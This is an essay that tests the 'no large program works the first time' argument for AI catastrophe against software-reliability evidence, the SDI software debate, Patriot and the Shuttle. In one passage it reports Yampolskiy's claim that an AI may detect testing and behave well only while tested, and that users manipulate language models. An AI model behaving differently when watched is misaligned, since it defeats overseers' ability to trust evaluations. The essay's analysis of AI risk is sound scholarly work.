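# Whether complex software ever works correctly on its first deployment

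## The claim that no large program works the first time

Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that outperforms all humans in every domain. Some people who expect such a system to end in disaster draw on an argument from software engineering. They point out that large programs have always contained mistakes when first deployed, and that programmers have fixed them afterwards. A superintelligence that went wrong might leave nobody able to fix it. Aligning it, which means getting it to act as people want, would then have to succeed on the first attempt, and they believe that nothing so complex has ever worked the first time.

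Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the argument in 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would mean creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and then keeping it free of bugs for another hundred years or more, while it learns, modifies itself and meets hostile users. He said that the victim of an ordinary security breach gets a new password and a new credit card, but that with an existential risk there is only one chance.

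Yampolskiy said that users have manipulated every large language model into doing something its developers did not intend. Fridman objected that harm comes in degrees, with a big leap from an unintended act to a harmful one and another to an act that destroys civilisation. Yampolskiy answered that damage is proportionate to capability, so failures of today's systems do limited harm, but failures of a system able to affect all of humanity would do harm on that scale. Later in the conversation he cited his own collection of AI accidents, which includes a spell checker misspelling a word and a noughts-and-crosses program losing a game it should have drawn.

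That answer is only half convincing. A system's capability limits how much damage a failure can do, and the accidents in his collection are consistent with that limit. This doesn't show that a typical failure does the most damage possible. A bank's payment system could in principle wipe out every balance it holds, but most of its failures delay a transfer.

Yampolskiy restated the argument on the podcast The Great Simplification, recorded on 1 September 2026. He said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never has "a single slip up", no matter how much it improves itself or who attacks it, and he did not think that was "a property of complex software systems". Some colleagues, he said, respond that this is obvious, since everyone knows there is no safe software. In 2024 he had asked for a program with no bugs, whereas in 2026 he asked for one that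 never does anything wrong. Much of the argument depends on which of these standards is required.

### The argument in premises

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, presents the reasoning as a syllogism for readers to criticize. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. The version of the argument below is condensed and includes one premise from the comments.

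1. Building an aligned AGI is a large engineering task.
2. Humans have never completed a large engineering task without at least one mistake.
3. An AGI with even one mistake in its alignment will be unaligned, and given enough time an unaligned AGI will do something that harms human survival.
4. There is only one attempt.
5. So the attempt will fail, and people should not build an AGI until one of the premises changes.

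The original post did not include the premise that there is only one attempt. A commenter added it, attributing to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that failure would kill everyone, so there is only one try. This premise, called the one-shot requirement or the "first critical try", is that the first AI able to disempower humanity must be aligned on the first attempt, because failure would leave no second. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* lists Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth among those who hold this view, and Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI laboratories among those who do not.

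Most of the criticism in the thread was aimed at the step from one mistake to an unaligned AGI. The commenter 1a3orn thought it the most dubious premise, because deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, is notorious for continuing to work when programmers accidentally leave things out, and other branches of engineering don't equate one mistake with failure either. 1a3orn granted that some people think human values are fragile, so that getting them slightly wrong loses nearly everything, but noted that others dispute this.

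A reply then gave a calculation of how much alignment would be enough. If humanity wants an even chance of surviving ten years alongside a superintelligence that carries the same small risk every day, the daily chance of survival, *x*, must satisfy *x* to the power 3,652.5 = 0.5. This gives *x* ≈ 0.99981, or a risk of about one in 5,300 per day. Over Yampolskiy's hundred years, the tolerable risk falls to about one in 53,000 per day. These are severe demands, but they limit only how often disaster may strike, so a system could meet them and still contain mistakes.

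Another commenter disputed the claim about engineering history. "Launch a satellite" and "launch this particular satellite" are both large engineering tasks, or were in the last century. The first involved mistakes, but the second usually didn't, because engineers had already made and fixed their mistakes on earlier rockets and satellites. Mistakes in AI might likewise be found and fixed in systems that precede the dangerous one. The author conceded the point and offered to amend the premise to specify mistakes "on the first attempt".

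The amendment weakens the argument considerably. Once the premise is about first attempts, someone has to show that the first dangerous AI is a first attempt in the relevant sense, and not the latest in a long series. The commenter also gave no figures for satellites, and "no mistakes" is probably too strong. A satellite that reaches orbit and does its job may have many software errors that never mattered. The two sides seem to have meant different things by "mistake".

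### Faults, failures and first use

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish faults from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system. A fault, or bug, is a mistake in a program, whether or not it ever causes a failure. The lecture slides *Dependability foundations* describe a failure as the point where a system stops delivering the intended service. According to *Facing the Facts* (2008), a fault may cause many failures or none, depending on the conditions of use.

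Even a very small program can give correct answers at first and still contain a bug. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Stephen Wolfram searched simple abstract computers called Turing machines for ones that add one to a number. Among those with three internal states and two symbols, 8,934 do it correctly. Others give the right answer for small numbers but fail on a larger one, and the best-hidden bugs first appear when the number is 15.

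Suppose a hospital pump uses one of these defective adders to count the doses of painkiller it gives in a day, so that it can stop at twenty. The program's specification, the statement of what it must do, is to return *n* + 1 for every whole number *n*. The fault has been there from the start, but the program counts the first fifteen doses correctly. At the sixteenth, it has to add one to 15 and instead returns, say, zero, which is a failure. The count restarts and never reaches twenty, so the pump never stops. If the patient dies, the failure is catastrophic, meaning that it has irreparably destroyed what the program was meant to protect. In a museum turnstile, the same fault would only make the day's attendance figures wrong.

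The pump's first use is on its first patient, when the program does its real job and errors have real consequences. Its first run came earlier, on a workbench. A technician who pressed the button ten times there would have found nothing wrong, but realistic testing, with a full day's twenty doses, would have caught the fault at the sixteenth. If a nurse reads the display every hour and can switch the pump off, there is a recovery path, a way to put things right after first use has begun.

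The specification can also be wrong. If the doctor ordered a limit of two doses and somebody wrote down twenty, a flawless adder would still harm the patient. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Learning to get things right first time*, a commenter with long experience in the industry said that code of any complexity can't be bug-free, usually because people can't write faultless requirements. Another participant thought that mathematical proof could deal with most bugs in the classical sense, and that the hard part for AI was making the specification refer to what people actually value.

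With these terms, "no large program works the first time" separates into four claims:

- No large program has ever been free of faults at its first use.
- No large program has ever come through its first use without a failure.
- No large program has ever come through its first use without a catastrophic failure.
- No large program has ever worked in first use without realistic testing beforehand.

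### How many faults a million lines contain

The claim about faults has the most evidence. Researchers and managers have counted faults per thousand lines of code for decades, and the counts are practically never zero. The most quoted figures come from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. *Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by Yegor Bugayenko, quotes the 2004 edition, which gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. For Microsoft, it gives 10 to 20 per thousand during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), a software tester's blog post, traces the Microsoft figures to a 1992 source. The same post attributes an industry average of 15 to 50 to *Code Complete*, perhaps from an earlier edition, and people still repeat that higher range.

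Other counts are in a similar range. Richard Cobb and Harlan Mills, whom Bugayenko also quotes, wrote in 1990 that 20 to 60 fixes per thousand lines were not unusual in normal development. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) cites an early count by Akiyama of 23 per thousand lines. In *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012) pooled published figures from 57 studies from 1992 to 2010 and found a mean of 5.9 for Java projects. They could not always tell whether a figure came from testing or from after release.

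*Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a project of 22,444 lines. In-house testing found 110 faults, or 4.9 per thousand lines, and users reported two more after release, or 0.089 per thousand. The paper presents the post-release rate as a description rather than a robust estimate because it rests on only two faults. *Defect ratios* (2009), a weak source, is a forum post that copies figures from a book on cost estimation. It gives a range of 4 to 100 errors per thousand lines for programs above 512,000 lines, a class that includes million-line programs.

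Multiplying each rate by a thousand gives the expected number in a program of a million lines.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Per 1,000 lines | In a million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb and Mills, 1990 | fixes in normal development | 20–60 | 20,000–60,000 |
| Microsoft, 1992 | faults found in testing | 10–20 | 10,000–20,000 |
| Microsoft, 1992 | faults in released product | 0.5 | 500 |
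| McConnell, 2004 | errors in delivered software | 1–25 | 1,000–25,000 |
| *Defect ratios* | errors, programs over 512,000 lines | 4–100 | 4,000–100,000 |
| Shah and colleagues | Java projects, phase often unclear | 5.9 | 5,900 |
| *Algorithm-driven Development* | faults users reported after release | 0.089 | 89 |

The multiplication gives only a rough estimate because faults do not spread evenly. O'Reilly's *Typical Errors*, an extract from McConnell's handbook, reports that IBM found 31 of the 425 classes (units of code) in one of its products to be error-prone. The evidence on size is also mixed. The forum post's ranges rise with the length of the program, but a 1984 study by Victor Basili and Barry Perricone, also quoted by Bugayenko, found that the larger modules within a program were less prone to error. Lines of code may also be the wrong measure. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026),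 an industrial case study, avoided it because much of a programmer's work consists of changing or deleting code, and a small edit can take far more effort than a huge mechanical one.

A more basic problem is that people can count only the faults they find. A program that nobody tests or uses has a recorded fault density of zero. IEEE, the engineering standards body, similarly wrote in a 1989 guide, in a passage Bugayenko reproduces, that a low value may indicate a good process and a good product, or a bad process. The figure of 89 in the last row therefore depends on how many people used the program and how heavily they used it.

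None of this supports the idea of a large program without faults. Even the lowest rate in the table leaves dozens of faults in a million lines, and Capers Jones, a longtime collector of software statistics quoted in the trade magazine eWeek, held that no method of removing defects is 100% effective. Programs with a machine-checked proof of correctness are the only serious candidates for an exception. For everything else, Yampolskiy's remark to Fridman that "there is always a bug" is a fair summary.

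### From faults to disaster

A program with many faults can still be likely to get through its first use without a catastrophic failure. Suppose, for simplicity, that a program has *N* faults and each has the same independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophic failure during first use. The chance of avoiding such a failure is then (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. For a program with 25,000 faults, the top of McConnell's range for delivered software, that chance is even if *p* is about one in 36,000. For one with 500 faults, the Microsoft figure, it is even if *p* is about one in 720. If *p* is one in a million, the program with 25,000 faults has a more than 97% chance of avoiding catastrophic failure.

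The forecast depends on *p* as much as on *N*, and fault densities contain no information about *p*. In another passage that Bugayenko reproduces, Norman Fenton and Martin Neil warned in 1999 against equating fault densities with failure rates, because doing so "does not stand up to empirical validation". IBM's records of how often individual faults caused failures are far more direct evidence than any count of faults per thousand lines.

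Yampolskiy argues that each fault in a superintelligence would carry a high risk. He told Fridman that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will run into trouble even if its makers have verified it to 99.9%. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, enough that even a very rare trigger will probably occur. This makes a failure of some kind likely. To conclude that the failure would end humanity, he also needs the claim that damage is proportionate to capability, and the history of bugs in payroll systems and word processors is no evidence for that claim.

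Some who accept the one-shot requirement do not use the zero-bug standard. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky writes that he is not asking for perfect or provable alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that, with present techniques, we can't expect even an AI that is not roughly certain to kill everyone. Showing that software can be useful while full of faults is a good reply to Yampolskiy's wording, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument.

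The claim that no large program gets through its first use without a failure is stronger than the claim about faults, and harder to judge because it depends heavily on how long first use lasts. If the pump's first patient needs only twelve doses, the fault remains but causes no failure. Over a year on a busy ward, some patient will need a sixteenth dose and the pump will fail. Yampolskiy's "hundred years or more" extends first use until almost any fault has time to cause a failure, which makes his claim easier to defend but less specific to a first try. The failure may also be minor, such as a wrong attendance figure.

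The syllogism needs the claim about catastrophic failure to reach its conclusion, but that claim is false as a universal statement about software. Banks, telephone networks and airlines have all introduced large new systems without destroying the services those systems supported. Fridman granted in the interview that current software is full of bugs that could do a great deal of damage, but added that "it still somehow works". Yampolskiy replied that makers of cars and drugs have to show that their products are safe, and that AI developers should carry the same burden. That is a reasonable view about regulation, but it is not evidence that new software always fails catastrophically. Some first uses do end in catastrophic failure, and the first use of a superintelligence might be one of them.

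The claim about testing is that large programs have worked in first use, but after trials under conditions close to the real ones. Where such trials are impossible, those successes are weak evidence that a new program will work. The computer scientists David Parnas and Herbert Lin argued along these lines in the 1980s against the software for a planned American missile shield, which nobody could test under the conditions of a nuclear war. Of the four claims, this one gives the pessimists their most usable argument, because it doesn't depend on software having to be perfect or on every large program having failed in first use.

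Another objection to the claim is that engineers who must get something right on the first try can build a simulation and make their mistakes there, as one commenter on *Learning to get things right first time* argued, using missile defence as the example. The post's author agreed that simulation would probably matter a great deal, but saw it as a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to doubt it. Yampolskiy thinks the method stops working for general AI. He said on The Great Simplification that testers know the edge cases of a narrow tool such as a flight scheduler and can check, for example, that no flight leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody has such a list for a system that does new physics. He had also told Fridman that a system may detect that it is being tested and behave well during the test. If so, even a long series of clean trials might not be a realistic test.

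## The missile-defence software debate, 1985 to 1988

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research effort that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" in the newspapers, studied whether satellites, radars and interceptors could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have had to run most of the defence system, which would first have been used in a nuclear war. From 1985, computer scientists argued over whether anyone could write software that would work that first time. Both sides used arguments that have since reappeared in the debate about superintelligence.

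### What the software had to do

The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the initiative's managers, set out the timetable of a missile attack in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile is bright, large and fragile for the several minutes its engines burn. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to hit them, as they re-enter the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. The whole war might therefore be over in little more than half an hour, and missiles launched from submarines would allow even less time.

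In that time the software had to detect the launches, work out where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets, aim them, check for hits and try again. Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, puts the load at thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. A 1983 official study estimated that the program would need 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later put the figure above 40 million. At Microsoft's rate of 0.5 faults per thousand lines of released software, 10 million lines would contain 5,000 faults and 40 million would contain 20,000.

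The most critical part was "battle management", the software that coordinated everything else. Nothing could make up for its failure, whereas other sensors might make up for a software failure in one type of sensor.

### Parnas's eight essays

David Parnas had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research, including over eight on software for military aircraft. He joined the advisory panel in 1985 and resigned on 28 June, after its first meeting. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, which appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He wrote that he was resigning for technical reasons and did not object to weapons work in general.

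His first essay explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most traditional machines, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes and then with twenty can be fairly sure how it will behave at fifteen. Digital devices lack this continuity, but early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has a great many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one small circuit exhaustively. Software has far more states than hardware, and it has neither the continuity nor the repetition that would make testing easier. The defective adder in the hospital pump is a small example, because its correct answers up to 14 did not show that it would be correct at 15.

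The software engineer John Shore used a calculation to show how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impossible. A calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers, positive or negative, must handle about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. Testing them all at one per second would take about 1.3 billion years. A modern computer running a billion tests per second could finish in fifteen months. But addition is about the simplest thing a program does, and each additional input multiplies the number of cases.

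In his second essay, Parnas argued that the missile shield's programmers would not know the characteristics of the enemy's weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They also would not know which of their own computers and communication links would survive. Above all, they could not test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. Parnas claimed that nobody had ever installed a large software system "without extensive testing under realistic conditions". Even a minor change to military aircraft software led to ground tests and then to flight tests in near-battle conditions, and faults still showed up in combat.

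A war of half an hour would also leave no time to repair the software. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to modify software, and Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable," he wrote. Adams reports estimates that fixing a known fault has a 5 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new one. At 50 per cent, removing 100 faults takes about 200 repairs on average, because half of the repairs add another fault.

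The third essay describes programming as a craft of trial and error. Managers release a program when they consider that testers are finding new faults slowly enough, and users learn to work around the faults that remain. When several computers run at once, events can happen in many more orders, and Parnas cited a Space Shuttle launch that an unlucky combination of events had delayed.

Parnas had spent years trying to find out whether better methods could remove the need for all this testing. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs using the best academic methods. People expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced the number of faults and the amount of testing but didn't eliminate either. They also worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Parnas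 wrote that he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted, and he didn't expect another 20 years of research to change that.

He had even less faith in artificial intelligence, which in the 1980s often meant programs made of rules of thumb collected from human experts. Programmers added a new rule whenever they met a case the old rules did not cover, so nobody could predict when the program would fail. Nor could any human expert reliably tell warheads from decoys. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, would need a specification people could trust.

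The same difficulty limited mathematical proof. The proofs that Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. Large proofs that only their author reads are themselves unreliable. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on very unrealistic assumptions. The shield would have to work with parts of it destroyed. Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

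Parnas's argument is strongest on testing and recovery, because it explains why developers couldn't make the software reliable in the usual way. Its historical premise is that nobody has ever installed a large system without realistic testing. If so, there are no past successes or failures of such systems to judge by. That is a good reason to withhold trust, but it doesn't show that such a system would fail. Parnas mostly kept to the weaker conclusion, writing that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

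The initiative's managers conceded part of this. Mohr (1985), in the New York Times report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, quotes Commander James Offutt, a deputy director, as saying it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. Offutt said that the research aimed to find better ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Officials later also disputed the historical premise, saying that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without complete system tests. These are partial counterexamples. No one had tested a full salvo of Minutemen, but crews had fired single missiles many times.

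### Lin's slogan and the finding of 1988

Mohr also quoted Herbert Lin, then a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said the basic lesson was that "no program works the first time". This is the version of the argument people remember. It is much looser than what Parnas wrote, because it leaves out testing and doesn't distinguish a program's first run from its first use. Parnas also wrote that programmers expect mistakes on a first run, but his case against SDI concerned first use.

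Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to assess the software, and the agency published its assessment in *SDI* (1988). Its advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, though the agency alone took responsibility for the conclusions. The agency judged that there was "a significant probability (i.e., one large enough to take seriously)" that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war.

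"Catastrophic failure" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate. The Office of Technology Assessment defined it as performance at 10 per cent or less of the expected level, and called the figure arbitrary. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000 and let the other 9,000 through.

The agency did not calculate the probability, and it argued that nobody could. Engineers usually measure hardware reliability by mean time between failures, which assumes that parts fail randomly and independently. But software faults cause failures when particular inputs coincide with particular internal states, and one failure often sets off others. A spare copy of a failed program doesn't help, because it will fail in the same way under the same conditions. The agency therefore based its judgement on a comparison, listing seven characteristics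 of large systems that people have come to trust and asking which of the seven SDI would share.

| What trusted systems have | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rough use in practice | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that designers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that stay stable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
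| A design that is simple | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| A disciplined process of development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Safeguard, the middle case, was an American missile defence of the 1970s. SDI lacked the first five characteristics, and the last two were unknown because no design existed yet. Unlike ordinary software, SDI would have requirements partly controlled by an opponent. Whenever the Soviet Union changed its weapons, American programmers would have to change a working program. Every change would require new tests, and repairs to old, complex programs eventually introduce faults faster than they remove them.

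Simulated battles would be of limited help in testing the software. Engineers normally validate a simulator by checking its predictions against the real thing, but they could not check these against a nuclear war with an enemy who was hiding his countermeasures. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that failures in simulation would be good evidence against the software, while success would give some confidence, though nobody could measure how much. It also thought the software might never pass its peacetime tests, because fixing a problem found in one test might cause the next test to fail.

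The seven characteristics are sensible, but the comparison does not produce a forecast. Nobody knows how many systems without them have failed, or how badly, and the list came partly from systems that had turned out well. "Large enough to take seriously" is about as much as the evidence could support, which is much weaker than saying that the shield could not work.

Some of the agency's opponents answered the stronger claim. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the agency concluded that the system "would be unreliable", and calls that conclusion incorrect. It also rejects the claim that Soviet jamming could easily cut the communication links.

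### The Eastport group's answer

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave the fullest reply to him. The group, chaired by Danny Cohen, agreed with him that software of this size would contain faults, that it could not be tested at full scale short of war, and that no single technique, including program proof and artificial intelligence, would solve the problem. But it concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", provided that the designers chose the right architecture.

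The panel thought the contractors had chosen the wrong design. They had designed the sensors and weapons first and left the controlling software to be added later, at less than five per cent of the total cost. Their designs relied on a central file that tracked every object in the sky, so any part of the system might depend on any other. The panel proposed organising the satellites into battle groups that could fight largely on their own, with a central command for the highest-level decisions. Tight coordination between groups would mainly prevent two weapons from firing at the same target. The panel estimated that this improved performance by only about 20 per cent, and was willing to give that up for simpler software.

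The larger benefit of building the defence from nearly independent groups would be in testing, since planners could infer the whole system's performance from tests of a part. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that people trusted the American nuclear arsenal even though nobody had tested that at full scale either. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel also wanted to feed simulated attacks to the satellites in orbit, so that testing would continue throughout the system's life.

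This is a serious answer to Parnas because it tries to change the condition his argument depended on. Its weakness is that battle groups described as "independent" may still fail together. Suppose there are fifty groups, each with a one-in-ten chance of a software failure. If the failures are independent, about five groups will fail, and the chance that 45 or more fail is around one in 10³⁹. If every group runs the same program and a Soviet decoy can trigger the same fault in all of them, there is a one-in-ten chance that all fifty fail together. The average loss is five groups in both cases, but only the second carries a real danger of losing nearly all of them.

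Parnas had anticipated part of this. He wrote that he had seen software survive the loss of components only when past experience made the likely failures predictable, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. Giving the groups different programs would make shared faults less likely, but it would mean writing and testing several programs. The Office of Technology Assessment added that exchanging a little information reliably is almost as hard to program as exchanging a lot, and that the analysis behind the 20 per cent figure had not been made available.

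Testing the parts may also miss problems that appear only when the parts work together. Adams describes an exercise with the American military's worldwide command network, which carried messages well in routine use but slowed drastically when more regional centres joined. The Eastport Study Group itself warned that complex systems can work perfectly under light loads and fail under heavy ones. It therefore wanted less coordination, but all the groups would still face their first heavy load on the same day.

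The two sides also disagreed about the goal. According to Adams, Parnas took as the standard Reagan's phrase about making nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete, while Cohen regarded any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", and thought they would do their job if they left Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. The initiative's managers likewise said that neither they nor Reagan had ever promised a leakproof shield. In their exchange with Lin and Parnas in *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz objected that each of their critics was pursuing his own "crusade", and that the panel's job had been to give technical advice, not to propose national policy.

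A modest goal makes software errors more tolerable. A defence that stops 90 per cent of 10,000 warheads still lets 1,000 through, which would be ruinous for cities but might protect enough missile silos to make an attack pointless. The Office of Technology Assessment's finding about catastrophic failure still applies, however, because the agency defined such failure relative to expected performance. A defence expected to stop 2,000 warheads fails catastrophically if it stops 200. The agency therefore thought that even modest goals would not justify high confidence.

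The agency saw one way the system could succeed without reliable software. If it passed every peacetime test, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could tell whether it would work in a war, and that uncertainty might deter a Soviet attack. Without an attack, nobody would find out how the software performed in battle.

### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought his colleagues were presenting political opinions as technical results. In August 1985 he drafted a *Statement on SDI* in response. Anthony Ralston had told the journal Science that there was no prospect of writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. McCarthy replied that no principle of computer science ruled it out. He argued that large projects had succeeded or failed depending on planning, management, resources and basic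 feasibility, and he cited AT&T's telephone-switching program, with close to 50 million lines, as a success. He also thought that neither mathematical methods nor simulation had been fully explored for systems where ordinary debugging was too costly or dangerous.

In December he tried to add evidence in an unfinished draft, also called *Statement on SDI* (1985). It proposes a survey of earlier large systems to find what share of their failures came from faults in programs, and how much of their delay, overspending and total cost came from software. McCarthy didn't have the answers, and offered what he called impressions from reading the newspapers. Software failures seemed very few compared with hardware failures, even in the Shuttle program, and software seemed to be a small part of the cost of most military systems. He inferred that SDI could put much more effort into software if it needed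 to.

He was right that no theorem ruled out success, and his proposed survey was a better idea than trading slogans. But the impressions are weak evidence. A ratio of software failures to hardware failures doesn't show how often either kind occurs, and the spacecraft had flown after long testing, which SDI would lack. More money might not have helped much, since the main obstacles Parnas identified were the lack of a realistic test and the lack of time for repairs.

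The telephone network was the favourite example on McCarthy's side. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, told the Senate that systems on the ground had already demonstrated most of the essential attributes of battle management, and that the most relevant was the public telephone network. Some of the people who designed and maintained its switches disagreed. In a letter to Congress, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. They estimated that the software had about one fault per thousand lines when first installed, and said that testing and simulation could not find these faults. At that rate, 50 million new lines would contain 50,000 faults. The network is still an answer to Ralston, though an unexpected one, because it worked without every line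 being correct.

The telephone network worked reliably because its engineers could watch real traffic, predict the load, replace a bad program with its predecessor and route calls around a broken switching centre. These advantages did not prevent an outage on 15 January 1990. One of AT&T's long-distance switches, in New York, had a minor fault and reset itself. After it restarted, the timing of its messages to neighbouring switches triggered a programming mistake in an upgrade that AT&T had installed the month before. Those switches also reset, and their messages caused others to do the same. For about nine hours, the network failed to connect roughly half of attempted calls.

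The outage weakened the comparison with SDI, because the telephone network had all seven characteristics in the agency's table, no enemy was attacking it, and the upgrade had already carried real calls for a month. It also weakened the case for expecting separate units to fail separately. Each switch could work on its own, but the switches shared a program, and the procedure for recovering from a fault spread the failure. Rerouting works well only while most of the neighbouring switches are working.

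The outage is, however, weak evidence that complex software fails catastrophically. About half of the calls went through, so the outage did not meet the 90 per cent definition of catastrophic failure. Engineers had the network working again the same day, but a missile defence that was down for nine hours would have been restored too late to stop an attack.

### Safeguard and Patriot

Missile defences that the United States did build give some further evidence. Safeguard was meant to protect a small area against incoming warheads with ground-based radars and interceptors. Its developers could learn from a long line of earlier systems, going back to the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. One of these devices, the M-9, eventually achieved a 90 per cent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. Most later systems in the line changed only one or two components at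 a time.

For Safeguard's most realistic tests, engineers installed a version of the system on the Pacific atoll of Kwajalein and fired one or two missiles at it at a time. During tests of the prototype, they found that the software was designed to tolerate the wrong set of faults. They had planned for such changes, so they corrected it within a few weeks by altering perhaps a tenth of the operational code. The Office of Technology Assessment used this example to show the value of designing for dependability from the start. The example also shows that near-realistic tests can uncover design errors, although one or two missiles are very different from a full attack with decoys, and Safeguard was never used in battle.

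The American army used Patriot, a mobile anti-aircraft system it had adapted to shoot down missiles, in the Gulf War of 1991. On 25 February a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained the cause in a 1992 report.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers stored a value about 0.000000095 too low. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to about 3.6 million × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds. To follow a target, the radar predicts where it will be next and searches only there.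 The auditors calculated that the error had moved this search area by 687 metres, so the radar searched the wrong place and found no Scud.

The fault had been harmless as long as crews used Patriot as its designers intended, moving it often and running it for a few hours at a time. Restarting the computer reset the clock and took about a minute. On 11 February the army learned from Israeli data that Patriot lost accuracy after only eight hours of continuous running. Programmers finished a correction on 16 February. On 21 February the army warned crews against "very long" running times but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

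The episode fits what Parnas had written about military software. Earlier testing had missed a fault that appeared under real war conditions, and it was corrected by modifying the software in the field. Patriot batteries had already been firing at Scuds for more than five weeks, so this was not a failure in first use. The war lasted long enough for someone to notice the problem and write a correction, although it arrived too late for the soldiers at Dhahran. The new software was delivered 15 days after the Israeli warning, whereas an SDI battle would have allowed about half an hour.

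The United States never built the full SDI system, so its software never faced a missile attack. The prediction that the software would fail catastrophically in first use was therefore never tested, nor was the Eastport group's belief that a decentralised design would prevent such a failure.

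## The first Space Shuttle launch, 1981

Parnas gave the first Shuttle launch as an example of unlucky timing. On Friday 10 April 1981, John Young and Robert Crippen were waiting to take the orbiter *Columbia* into space. About 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the four main ones, and NASA postponed the launch. *Columbia* took off on Sunday with the fault still in its software and landed safely two days later.

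In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), John Garman, deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, blamed "a very small, very improbable, very intricate, and very old mistake".

### Four computers and a fifth

The Shuttle could not fly without its computers. When a pilot moved the control stick, the computers read the movement and sent commands to the engines and control surfaces. Most of these systems had no manual alternative. The software was also unusually large for its time. *Design, development, integration* (Madden and Rone, 1984) puts it at 30 times the size of the Saturn V's, the rocket used for the Moon missions.

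NASA wanted the Shuttle to stay fully operational after one failure and to return safely after a second. Two computers can outvote a faulty third, so the Shuttle needed four to have three left after the first failure. All four ran the same program, which IBM wrote in Houston. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, Spector and Gifford's 1984 interview with IBM's engineers, describes how the voting worked. Each computer controlled one of four hydraulic ports on the device that moved a control surface. If one computer sent a wrong command, the other three ports physically overpowered its port.

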